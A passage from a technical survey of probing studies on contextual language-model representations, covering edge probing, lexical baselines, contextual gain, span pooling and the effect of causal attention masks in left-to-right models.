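In GPT, which reads from left to right, probes on words before the target performed at chance, as expected. Probes on every word after the subject recovered the subject's number and gender almost perfectly, and those on the verb and the object's words did the same for the subject's animacy. Oddly, the subject's animacy was harder to recover from the subject noun than from later words, and the object noun's vector carried more information about the subject than about the object. Klafka and Ettinger do not claim to have found the cause, but one possible reason is that GPT's upper layers help predict the next word,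 which can displace information about the current one.

Verb properties were generally harder to recover than noun properties. The causative alternation was the easiest verb property to recover for all three encoders. Tense was weakest in BERT, and the dynamic-stative contrast was weakest in ELMo.

### Longer distances and exact words

Every word in a five-word sentence is close to every other, so Klafka and Ettinger inserted a clause after the subject and adjectives before the object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge." The verb is now four words from the subject instead of one, and the object noun is nine words away instead of three. The patterns stayed much the same, except that the subject's number became much harder to recover from ELMo's vector for the object noun.

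This suggests that the earlier results did not depend on the words being so close together. The evidence is weaker for number, though, because "was" in the inserted clause is also singular. An encoder could pass that information from "was" to the verb, two words away, without carrying it from "lawyer".

In a further test, the classifier had to identify the exact subject noun from 30 candidates, so guessing would give 3.3% accuracy. BERT's vectors held this information fairly evenly across the sentence, and so did GPT's from the subject onward. In ELMo, it dropped sharply on the determiners and the object noun. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, and Klafka and Ettinger infer that encoders pass on general properties of a word more reliably than its identity. This is plausible, but choosing among 30 nouns is also harder than choosing between singular and plural.

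The identity results also raise a problem for the main experiment. Each task used 100 target words, so a word would appear in about 40 of the 4,000 training sentences. If the same nouns recur in the test sentences, a probe could learn to detect traces of "waitress" and label them feminine, without any general signal for gender. Conneau and colleagues had blocked this shortcut in their tense and number tasks by using different target words for training and testing. The shortcut cannot easily explain near-perfect scores, since probes identified the noun less accurately than that, but it could account for some of the 75% on gender.

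### Tight control against natural text

Static vectors score at chance on a neighbour probe's task, so their score does not need to be subtracted from the probe's. A score of 75% on a balanced task shows that information has moved from one word to another. Edge probing has to compare the scores from contextual and static vectors, because in ordinary text the marked words often hint at the label.

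In Klafka and Ettinger's controlled sentences, the subject is always the first noun and always precedes the verb, so a probe that recovers the subject's number may be reading the number of the first noun, whatever its grammatical role. The pattern also excludes passives such as "The judge was questioned by the lawyer", in which the grammatical subject is not the person who acts. Tenney and colleagues used data with existing annotations that contain passives, long phrases, rare words and many kinds of relation, a range that would be hard to cover with templates. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well contextual vectors work on real sentences, while Klafka and Ettinger's show more clearly which word's information is present at which position.

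Neighbour probes can also run on natural text if they predict the neighbouring word itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, did this on the English Web Treebank, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Their probe identified the next word from one BERT vector 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%, each at its best layer. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for those three steps away. At the embedding layer, it was only about 12% even for immediate neighbours.

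Kunz and Kuhlmann use these results to challenge a common defence of single-token probes, the claim that a classifier given one vector cannot combine several words. If that vector contains a compressed copy of the neighbouring words, the classifier can combine them. It could label "Met" as a noun by recovering "the" and "is" from the vector and applying a rule that the classifier itself learned. Their context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identities of nearby words. Limiting the input to one vector therefore makes it clearer where the information is, but doesn't show whether the encoder had already turned it into something like a part of speech.

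Later work has recovered much more text from single vectors. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the vector of a passage's last token into input for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the passage. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this recovered roughly half of the tokens. The share fell for longer passages, but the general meaning was preserved better than the exact tokens. The second model is a large language model that can guess likely words, so this method is much more powerful than the probes in the edge suite.

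The amount of recoverable context also depends on the kind of token. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained copies of several language models to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's vectors. Determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. Klafka and Ettinger similarly found that the subject's identity was easiest to read in GPT from the second "the". A determiner has little meaning of its own, which may leave more room in its vector for information about the rest of the sentence.

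However, a failed neighbour probe does not prove that context is missing. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify nearby tokens from a single vector. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy on the preceding tokens, and even on the current one, fell sharply within the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that in a name like "Star Wars" the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole. If they are right, a neighbour probe on "Wars" would fail to identify "Star" at the same layers where an edge probe could best recognise a film title.

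## Separating surrounding context from the words inside the span

To measure what context adds, researchers have to subtract the score an edge probe gets from the marked words alone. On entities, the probe scores 95.6 with ELMo's contextual vectors and 92.0 with its context-free vectors for the same words, so context adds only 3.6 points. The context-free score is high because a word like "Disney" usually names a company wherever it appears. On relations, the scores are 77.8 and 55.7, so context adds 22.1 points.

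### What the marked words reveal

A reader could tell the subject from the object in "the chef chopped the onion" even if the words were in random order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested how well a probe can do with such guesses. They trained small classifiers on BERT and GPT-2 vectors to tell subjects from objects, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They then divided the test nouns into those whose role a probe guessed correctly from the static embedding and those whose role it guessed wrong.

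For nouns in their expected role, the probe's accuracy was high at every layer. For nouns in an unexpected role, such as inanimate subjects, the early layers mostly reflected the noun's usual role, and the probe became accurate only in later layers. Expected roles are so much more common that the average over all nouns was high at every layer. Most of the score in BERT's lowest layers comes from the nouns themselves, so the high average does not show that those layers already record grammatical role.

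Names are just as informative. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020), systems that receive only a word score about 20 F1 points higher on all three datasets than systems that receive only its context. A classifier could label 70.5% of the entity test items in OntoNotes by recalling identical training items, according to *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*.

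### The lexical baseline and the contextual gain

A lexical baseline is the same probe trained on context-free vectors, which Tenney and colleagues took from the bottom of each encoder. For BERT and GPT, they are the embeddings of word pieces. For ELMo, they come from a small network that builds a vector from a word's letters, and for CoVe they are the GloVe vectors that it takes as input. The contextual gain is the difference between the two scores:

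contextual gain = F1(full) − F1(lexical)

The table gives the scores for ELMo and BERT-large (24 layers), both with learned layer weights. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the listed scores.

| Task | ELMo lexical | ELMo full | Gain | BERT-large lexical | BERT-large full | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
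| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles, all | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Core roles | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
| Non-core roles | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
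| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |
| Average | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 | 75.2 | 87.3 | 12.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 for proto-roles and ±0.5 or smaller for most other tasks. Winograd coreference is much noisier, at ±3 for most encoders and ±6 for BERT-large. ELMo's loss of 0.8 points on that task is well within the margin of error. A real loss would be surprising, because the full vectors include the context-free ones and the probe could learn to ignore the rest.

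A small gain can mean that context adds little or that the baseline left little to add. To tell these apart, Tenney and colleagues also report the relative reduction in error, counting the distance from 100 as error. On OntoNotes coreference, BERT-large reduces the error from 24.3 to 8.6:

(91.4 − 75.7) / (100 − 75.7) = 15.7 / 24.3 = 65%

The same calculation gives 74% for parts of speech and 58% for constituents, although the gain in points is twice as large for constituents. Context resolves most of the cases where the word alone doesn't determine the part of speech, but there are few such cases.

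Gains are harder to compare between encoders because each has its own baseline. On constituents, CoVe gains 25.4 points and ELMo 15.4, but ELMo has the higher full score, 84.6 against 81.6. CoVe gains more because its baseline is lower. That baseline is GloVe, which has one vector per whole word and scores 56.1, while ELMo's baseline is its lowest layer, which builds vectors from letters and scores 69.1. Tenney and colleagues suggest that this layer handles word endings better, and an ending like "-ing" carries a good deal of information about the phrase around it.

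The term "gain" also has a second use in the literature. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) defines it as the improvement over a randomly initialised copy of the encoder, which measures what training contributed. (Conditional probing, a later alternative to subtracting scores, gives the probe the word's embedding and asks what the contextual vector adds to it.)

### Does context help syntax more than semantics?

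Tenney and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors help mainly on syntactic tasks and much less on semantic ones. Their best evidence comes from comparing core semantic roles, which closely follow the grammar, with non-core roles such as purpose and cause. ELMo's lexical baseline scores about the same on both (73.6 and 75.4), but context adds 19.0 points on the core roles and only 8.8 on the others. Both tests use the same corpus and the same kind of probe, so few other differences could explain the result. The main one is that the core roles have more training data (411,000 targets against 170,000) and fewer labels (6 against 21).

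Context also adds little on the proto-role datasets, only 1.0 to 4.7 points for ELMo and 2.5 to 6.2 for BERT-large. However, these datasets have fewer than 8,000 training targets each, so the probe may have had too little data to use what the vectors contain. The lexical baseline is also strong, at around 80, probably because a verb like "endorsed" suggests that whoever did it was aware of doing so, whatever else is in the sentence.

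Coreference fits the conclusion much less well. ELMo gains 8.7 points on coreference, less than on dependencies, but BERT-large gains 15.7, slightly more than its 15.2 on dependencies. GPT is also an exception, gaining 14.5 points on coreference with learned layer weights. The contrast between syntax and semantics therefore depends partly on the encoder.

Relation classification has the largest gain of any task for both encoders. Tenney and colleagues added this task in the revised version of their paper to learn more about semantics, and the result seems to contradict their conclusion. They suspected that many relations are easy to label from a single key word elsewhere in the sentence. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the word "caused" is almost enough to identify the relation.

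To test this, they extended the lexical baseline with a bag-of-words feature, which tells the probe which words occur in the sentence but not where. The useful measure here is the share of the gap that the extended baseline closes:

share closed = [F1(extended) − F1(lexical)] / [F1(full) − F1(lexical)]

On relations, the bag of words closed more than 70% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, or more than 15 of the 22.1 points. It closed 20 to 50% on entities, depending on the encoder, and much less on the other tasks. (A ratio of the same form can have different endpoints. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a frozen model gets from a random baseline towards a fully fine-tuned model, so its percentages are not comparable with these.)

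The large gain on relations is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent relations, because most of the gain could come from vectors that only record which words are present. Kunz and Kuhlmann likewise argue that beating a lexical baseline cannot rule out the hypothesis that a probe uses only the identities of nearby words, which they call the context-only hypothesis.

Some labels cannot be determined from a list of the sentence's words. Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", which contain the same words as the originals. In BERT's higher layers, their probes correctly classified the nouns as subjects or objects in both versions. When the researchers instead shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, new probes performed near chance on nouns in unexpected roles. BERT's vectors evidently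 reflect exact word order when the words alone would suggest the wrong roles.

OntoNotes coreference is a better counterexample to Tenney and colleagues' conclusion than relations are, because the bag of words closed so little of the gap there. The harder Winograd set may be another. BERT-large's gain of 8.4 points on it is probably real, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The score of 61.4 is an average over five runs, each on a random 80% of the training data, and individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s. BERT's weights were frozen throughout, so this spread reflects differences in how the probe trained. If the baseline has the usual margin of error of 3 points and the two errors are independent, the gain is 8.4 ± 6.7.

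Whether a task is "syntactic" or "semantic" is a poor predictor of how much context will help. Results for core roles and proto-roles fit the distinction, but those for coreference in BERT-large do not, and success on the relation task depends mostly on noticing key words.

### How far the information travels

ELMo could earn its gains just by copying the words next to a span into the span's vectors. To see how much nearby words can explain, Tenney and colleagues replaced the probe's first layer with a convolution, which combines each token's context-free vector with those of its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the projected vector for token i is

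uᵢ = A₋₁ eᵢ₋₁ + A₀ eᵢ + A₁ eᵢ₊₁ + b

where the vectors e come from ELMo's lowest layer and the probe learns the matrices A and the vector b. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the vector for "I" now includes "eat", and the vector for "eat" includes both "I" and "strawberry". The rest of the probe stays the same.

Averaged over the tasks, adding one neighbouring token on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and adding two closed 79%. If these are shares of the average gap of 9.1 points, the nearest neighbours add about 6.5 points and the next pair adds only about 0.6 more.

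The wider convolution matched ELMo on constituents. Tenney and colleagues say that it captured 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and core roles. They presumably mean the gain over the lexical baseline, because that baseline already reaches 93% of ELMo's part-of-speech score. The convolution fell further short on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles, and they infer that ELMo's improvements on these tasks are largely due to long-range information.

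That inference is shakier than the result for syntax. ELMo learned about word sequences from a huge amount of text, but the convolution has to learn how neighbouring words affect the answer from the task's labels, so it may fail to use words within its window. The share is also meaningless where the gap is tiny, as on the smaller proto-role set, where ELMo's gain is 1.0 point, about the size of the uncertainty in the scores.

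An earlier parsing experiment shows that the method of combining words can matter a lot even when the words are the same. In *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018) built a parser around an LSTM and retrained it with only a few words visible on either side of each span boundary. With three words on each side, it scored 89.9, compared with 92.2 for the full sentence. When they replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network and kept the same three words, the best score was 83.4. The 6.5-point difference comes from how the networks combine the words, not from how far away the words are. A convolution differs from their feedforward network, but the result shows that a simple local baseline can understate how much information local words carry.

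Shortening the encoder's context, as Gaddy and colleagues did, is a fairer test of the effect of distance than adding neighbours to a probe, because the same kind of network processes both the short and the long context. They found that a small part of the parser's performance depended on words more than ten positions away. Shuffling these distant words also reduced performance, though less than removing them, so their order mattered as well as their presence. These results describe an LSTM trained to parse, whereas ELMo was trained without parse trees.

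Tenney and colleagues also tested the effect of distance directly by sorting the dependency examples by the number of words between the two spans. Full ELMo's score was only 7 points lower when eight words separated the spans than when the spans were adjacent. The convolutions' scores fell rapidly with distance, as did those of a version of ELMo with random weights.

Comparing encoders at the same distance is more informative than the 7-point drop. Short and long dependencies have different mixes of labels, since an article is usually close to its noun while a subordinate clause can attach many words away. This difference may partly explain why scores change with distance, but at any given distance every encoder is tested on the same examples. ELMo's advantage on distant pairs is therefore good evidence that its vectors contain information from beyond the nearest two words. It does not show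 that information crossed the whole distance, because the probe receives both ends of the dependency and can match local clues from each.

Kahardipraja, Vyshnevska and Loáiciga (2020) tested much longer distances in *Exploring Span Representations in Neural Coreference Resolution*. They froze BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on coreference and trained a probe to decide whether two mentions refer to the same thing. With the larger BERT, F1 was only 7 points lower for mentions 250 tokens apart than for adjacent mentions. Its F1 reached a low of 75 at 451 to 475 tokens, where the smaller BERT fell to 67. Because the models were fine-tuned, these scores show what BERT can learn to carry, which may be more than it carries after pretraining alone. Distance also matters less for coreference than for dependencies, because a probe can match two occurrences of a name however far apart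 they are, without using any context.

Kahardipraja and colleagues' baseline uses vectors from BERT's final layer, which already contain context, although they describe it as based on lexical priors alone. Adding a convolution three tokens wide lowered the larger BERT's F1 from 91.7 to 90.4, and one five tokens wide lowered it to 88.3. This is consistent with the gains from adding neighbouring tokens in ELMo's case, where the convolution worked on vectors that contained no context.

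### Word order and combination inside the span

Pooling ignores word order, so the lexical baseline lacks both the surrounding sentence and the order of the words inside the span. It cannot distinguish "it is a global brand" from "is it a global brand", although one is a statement and the other a question, and the corpus gives them different constituent labels. If the encoder's vectors reflect this difference, the contextual gain rises even though no information came from outside the span.

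For a span of several words, the gain is therefore a sum of two parts. To separate them, one could run the same frozen encoder on the span alone, without the rest of the sentence, and train the probe on the resulting vectors:

F1(full) − F1(lexical) = [F1(alone) − F1(lexical)] + [F1(full) − F1(alone)]

The first bracket measures the gain from combining the span's words in the encoder. The second measures the gain from adding the surrounding words, which is what edge probing is meant to detect. For two spans, the encoder would have to process each one separately, because otherwise each would be context for the other.

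The size of the problem depends on the task. It doesn't arise for ELMo on parts of speech and dependencies, because every span is a single word and the lowest layer already encodes the whole word. ELMo's gains of 6.3 and 13.6 points on these tasks must therefore come from other words in the sentence. With BERT, the problem can affect even a single word, because the tokenizer may split a rare word into pieces. The lexical baseline pools those pieces without regard to order, while the upper layers can combine them into a word.

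Constituents are the most doubtful case. A person who reads only "is a global brand" can see that it is a verb phrase, so the surrounding sentence is hardly needed. Much of ELMo's 15.4-point gain may therefore reflect better handling of the phrase itself. Toshniwal and colleagues found that changing how the probe pools a span could move frozen encoders' constituent scores by more than 10 points, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how well the span's words are combined. The convolution matches ELMo on constituents, but it mixes neighbours inside the span as well as outside it, so its result is consistent with either source.

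In tasks on whole texts, a gain of this kind can be substantial even though there is no surrounding sentence. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe classifies written descriptions by emotion, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. It reaches 54.5% on a language model's embeddings, about the same as a classifier that uses only weighted word counts (54.6%), and 63.6% on the vectors of layer 11. The 9.1-point gain from embeddings to layer 11 presumably comes from the way the model combines the words of the description.

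For relations, the closest thing to the missing experiment is by Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*. They used TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples with 42 relation labels, and fine-tuned BERT on different versions of the input:

| Input to BERT | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 68.3 |
| Sentence with both names masked | 57.0 |
| The two names alone | 46.6 |
| The types of the two names alone | 27.7 |

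Here, adding the surrounding words to the two names raises the score by 21.7 points, so a large second bracket is plausible for relations. Adding the names to the masked sentence raises it by 11.3 points. These contributions overlap, because a pair of names can suggest a relation that the sentence also states. For instance, Peng and colleagues found that "Washington" occurred with only one of the possible relations in the training data, which seems to have misled the model about where someone was born.

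Unlike edge probing, the experiment fine-tunes BERT on each version of the input, so its scores show what the model can learn to do with that input. Another difference is that the names-only version puts both names into one input, where they can influence each other. The experiment also has no score for static embeddings, so the first bracket remains unknown.

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, come closer to measuring the first bracket. They ran BERT and four related models, all frozen, on two-word phrases, both alone and inside sentences from Wikipedia. For 3,345 pairs of phrases, they compared the similarity of the models' vectors with human ratings of how similar the phrases were in meaning. Averages of the two word vectors correlated best with the ratings. But in 410 of the pairs, the two phrases had the same words in opposite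 orders, such as "law school" and "school law". For these pairs, the correlations were often near zero when the phrases were presented alone, and somewhat higher when they were inside sentences.

Yu and Ettinger also trained a small classifier on the frozen vectors to recognise paraphrases. In one version, every pair of phrases shared exactly half its words, so the classifier could not use the amount of overlap. They conclude that the vectors reflect mainly the individual words, with little sign of more subtle combination. If that held for the edge probing tasks, the first bracket would be small and most of the gain would come from outside the span. It may well not hold, because these tests concern how similar two phrases are in meaning, while many edge probing labels are grammatical and require much cruder distinctions, such as telling a question from a statement rather than judging how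 far "school law" is from "law school".

Encoding a span alone can give the model an atypical input, as Yu and Ettinger acknowledge for two-word phrases. BERT learned from long passages of books and Wikipedia. If it handles fragments badly, F1(alone) will be too low, and the calculation will attribute too much to the surrounding words. A second lexical baseline could help check for this by reading the span's embeddings in order, for example with a small LSTM that stops at the span's edges. It would not require unusual input to the encoder, but it would have to learn word order from the labels.

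Choosing a label that depends on context outside the span can also reduce the confound. Besides shortening their parser's context, Gaddy and colleagues froze the parser and trained a new classifier to predict, from a span's vector, the label of the phrase containing the span. In "it is a global brand", the phrase around "a global brand" is a verb phrase, while in "a global brand won" it is the whole clause. The span's words are the same in both, so they can't be enough to tell the two cases apart. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the best possible guess from the span's own label. Some of that difference may come from the span's words, which carry more information than its label.

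## What a span can contain in models that read from left to right

A span's vectors can carry context from both sides in ELMo and BERT, but only from the left in GPT and most current models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) calls these decoder-only transformers the dominant architecture among large language models. An edge probe's score on such a model depends on whether the words that determine the label come before or after the span.

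### The attention mask

Attention weights come from a softmax over scores sᵢⱼ, which measure how strongly token i should draw on token j. A left-to-right model first adds a mask mᵢⱼ to each score. The mask is 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ if j > i:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + mᵢₖ)

Since exp(−∞) is 0, every later token gets a weight of exactly zero. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so the first layer's vector for token i depends only on the tokens up to i. The second layer combines first-layer vectors from those same positions, and the same restriction applies in every later layer. Adding layers therefore doesn't let information from a later token reach an earlier position.

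If two sentences begin with the same words, a left-to-right model computes identical vectors for those words, however the sentences continue. *Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) gives the example "Paris released a new album", where only the words after "Paris" show that the name refers to a musician. The vector for "Paris" is the same here as in "Paris is the capital of France", so a probe on that vector has to give both the same label. The vector may contain a prediction of what comes next, because these models are trained to predict the next token, but that prediction is also the same in both sentences.

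In a model that reads from left to right, the vectors of a span [i, j) cannot depend on token j or anything after it. Within the span, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "strawberry" in "strawberry ice cream" would be the same if the phrase were "strawberry jam", while the vector for "cream" can depend on the whole phrase and everything before it.

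When a probe reads two spans, only the later one can carry information about the other span and the words between them. The probe therefore misses only the words after the second span, while a probe that reads one span misses everything after that span.

### A verb and its two arguments

Consider "The lawyer questioned the judge" and "The lawyer questioned by the judge resigned". The first three words are the same, but in the second sentence the judge asks the questions. An edge probe for semantic roles reads the verb together with one argument at a time:

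| Spans the probe reads | Role in the first sentence | Role in the second sentence | Can the vectors differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "questioned" and "The lawyer" | A0 (the one who asks) | A1 (the one asked) | No |
| "questioned" and "the judge" | A1 | A0 | Yes, in "the judge" |

For the lawyer, both spans end before the sentences diverge, so the probe receives identical input for the two sentences and must get one wrong. It will probably predict A0, because a noun before an active-looking verb usually names the one who acts. With BERT, the word "by" could change the vectors for "questioned" and "lawyer", and the probe could get both sentences right.

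The evidence that decides the judge's role comes before the word "judge". The vector for "judge" can reflect whether "by" came before it, but the vector for "questioned" cannot. A probe can therefore recover the label from the pair, but the information about the relation has to be in the later span. Sentences like the second one are fairly rare in English, so the mask should only slightly reduce a left-to-right model's overall performance on semantic roles.

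The mask only determines what a later position can carry, and the position may carry less than the mask allows. In *Slot Machines* (2026), linear probes at successive positions in a text recovered the traits of the current entity well and those of the previous one less well. Accuracy fell quickly for more distant entities, except the first one in the text.

### GPT and BERT in the 2019 scores

If the mask matters, GPT should fall behind BERT mainly on labels for single words and names, where the words that decide the label often come afterwards. It should come closer to BERT on dependencies and semantic roles, where the probe also reads a second span. Tenney and colleagues published scores that allow a rough test, since GPT and the 12-layer BERT are similar in size. The table compares the two models' gains from the lexical baseline to the learned mixture of layers, and also gives each gain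 as a relative reduction in error.

| Task | Spans | GPT gain | BERT-base gain | GPT error reduction | BERT-base error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 58% | 72% |
| Entities | 1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 34% | 58% |
| Constituents | 1 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 56% | 58% |
| Dependencies | 2 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 74% | 75% |
| Semantic roles | 2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 68% | 65% |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 2 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 51% | 61% |
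| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 2 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 19% | 33% |
| Relations | 2 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 55% | 58% |

The results mostly fit this expectation. GPT does clearly worse than BERT on parts of speech and entities, and roughly as well on dependencies and semantic roles. The results for constituents look more like those for the two-span tasks, probably because the vector for a phrase's last token can include information from the whole phrase, which is often enough to identify the phrase's type.

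The exceptions are coreference and proto-roles, where GPT trails even though both tasks use two spans. This may be because the words that determine the label often come after both spans. In "the vase broke the window", the words after "broke" show that the vase is not the thing that broke. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the evidence for who "they" refers to comes after "they".

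Error reduction is a better measure than points gained here because the baselines differ, as they do for CoVe and ELMo. On semantic roles, GPT's embeddings alone score 67.7 and BERT's score 75.4, so GPT finishes 1.6 points below BERT even though it gains 6.1 points more. ELMo reads in both directions but gains fewer points than GPT on entities and parts of speech. Its error reductions on these tasks, 44% and 66%, fall between those of GPT and BERT.

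Even so, these numbers cannot isolate the effect of the mask. GPT and BERT split words differently, which changes both the baseline and the number of vectors in a span. BERT was trained on Wikipedia as well as books, and Wikipedia is full of names, so BERT's lead on entities may partly come from its training data. Tenney and colleagues tested one difference in data by retraining GPT on ELMo's news corpus. The average score rose by only 0.15 points, but we can infer little from that about the effect of Wikipedia or about entities in particular.

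The training objectives also differ, which may affect how easily a probe can read information from the left-hand context that both models share. The comparison depends on which layers the probe reads, too. On entities, GPT does slightly better when the probe reads the embedding and the top layer (92.9) than when it reads the mixture (92.5). With that method, BERT's lead in gain shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9.

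Two-way models also do better on a different kind of measurement, which has similar limitations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a score based on vector similarity, where lower values mean that word senses are better separated. The lowest value across layers is 0.29 for GPT-2, 0.25 for the two-way model ELECTRA and 0.21 for BERT. But the much larger LLaMA-2-13B reaches 0.26 even though its mask hides the right-hand context, so better use of the left-hand context may make up for some of what is missing.

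*Seq vs Seq* (2025) allows a better comparison because it provides pairs of two-way and left-to-right models trained with the same recipe. The two-way models are better at classification and retrieval, and the left-to-right models are better at generating text. Continued training with the other objective does not easily remove the difference. Edge probing these pairs would control for the data, but it couldn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective. The objective matters by itself, since *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that training first on next-token prediction and then on masked tokens works better than training on masked tokens alone.

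### Which token stands for the span

Researchers often represent a whole text by its first token in a two-way model and its last token in a left-to-right one. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) follows this convention. The last token is the natural choice in a left-to-right model because only it can draw on the whole text, but it doesn't always work best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the maximum over all tokens worked best for social and governance content.

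A span's last token can also draw on the whole span without storing all of it. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested what is stored by giving a model the vector of a name's last token and a prompt trained to make it write out the full name. The best models exactly reproduced up to 65% of names but only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models evidently handle names differently from arbitrary sequences. When the model could also read the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not in general store the whole name, since the model can look back at the earlier tokens when needed.

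Averaging the name's token vectors made the name easier to reproduce but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a linear map. The best pooling rule therefore depends on what the researcher wants to recover. An edge probe usually needs only a category, such as "organization", which the last token's vector can still contain even when it has lost the exact name.

The difference between rules can be large. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) probed Llama-based models for the class of a drug group. Probes on the sum of the span's vectors were almost perfect, while probes on single tokens did much worse. The paper takes this as evidence that the meaning is distributed across tokens. A simpler explanation may account for at least part of the gap, since the sum includes every word of the group's name and an early token's vector cannot contain information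 about the words after it.

The last-token rule also creates a problem for the lexical baseline. Suppose the span is "The Washington Post" and both probes read only the last token. The baseline receives the embedding of "Post", while the contextual vector can also carry information about "Washington". The contextual gain can then include information from "Washington", even though that word is inside the span. A fairer baseline would pool the embeddings of all the span's tokens.

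The problem is worse with the first token. In an unmodified left-to-right model, a probe on the first token of "The Washington Post" would have to identify a newspaper from "The" and whatever came before it. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* applies the edge probing format to BERT-base, T5-base and Llama-3-8B, and represents each span by its first token. But its Llama was converted with LLM2Vec, which switches on attention in both directions and then trains the model further. BERT and T5's encoder also read in both directions, so none of the three models tests the effect of the mask.

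The average scores were 62.9 for BERT, 58.7 for T5 and 58.8 for Llama. These are macro-averages, which weight rare labels as much as common ones, so they are not comparable with Tenney and colleagues' scores. Llama was slightly ahead of BERT on constituents, dependencies and proto-roles but far behind on entities, at 69.6 against 85.9. This may be because the converted model still gathers information about a name mainly at its last token, which the probe never reads.

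The experiment mainly tested whether adding a sentence's grammatical tree to the vectors helps the probe. Small networks that ignored the tree raised the averages by 4.5, 5.8 and 3.1 points respectively, more than graph networks that used it did. These gains show that a stronger classifier can get more information from the same frozen vectors. They don't show how much of that information came from context, because the experiment has no lexical baseline.

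### Giving a span its right-hand context

Removing the causal mask is the most direct way to give a span's vectors information from later words, but it changes the model being probed. Ewais and colleagues note that removing the mask when the model runs produces attention patterns unlike those in training, and further training to fix this means the encoder is no longer the original frozen one.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, give the model the text twice without changing the model itself. In "Paris released a new album. Paris released a new album", the vector for the second "Paris" can carry information from the first "album", which is to its left. On a benchmark of text embeddings, using the vectors from the second copy improved results by over 9% without training and by about 0.7% after fine-tuning.

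Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this method for names in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They read the last token of a name in the second copy and measured how well the vectors separated different entities with the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the embedding layer to 0.87 at layer 8. Since the names are the same, most of that rise must come from the surrounding words, though it combines the effects of the words before and after the name.

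Two studies compare repeated input with single input. With an adapted Qwen3-4B, Ewais and colleagues' system for finding and classifying names scored 70.9 F1 on repeated input and 55.7 on single input. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) tested seven left-to-right models on four labelling tasks and found that the first repetition helped most. Repetition also usually beat removing the mask. Mistral-7B averaged 83.8 with repetition and 83.3 without the mask, compared with 78.5 for RoBERTa, a much smaller two-way model. Both studies trained small additions to the models' weights, so the scores show how useful right-hand context is to a model that has learned to use it. They may overstate what a probe would find in frozen vectors.

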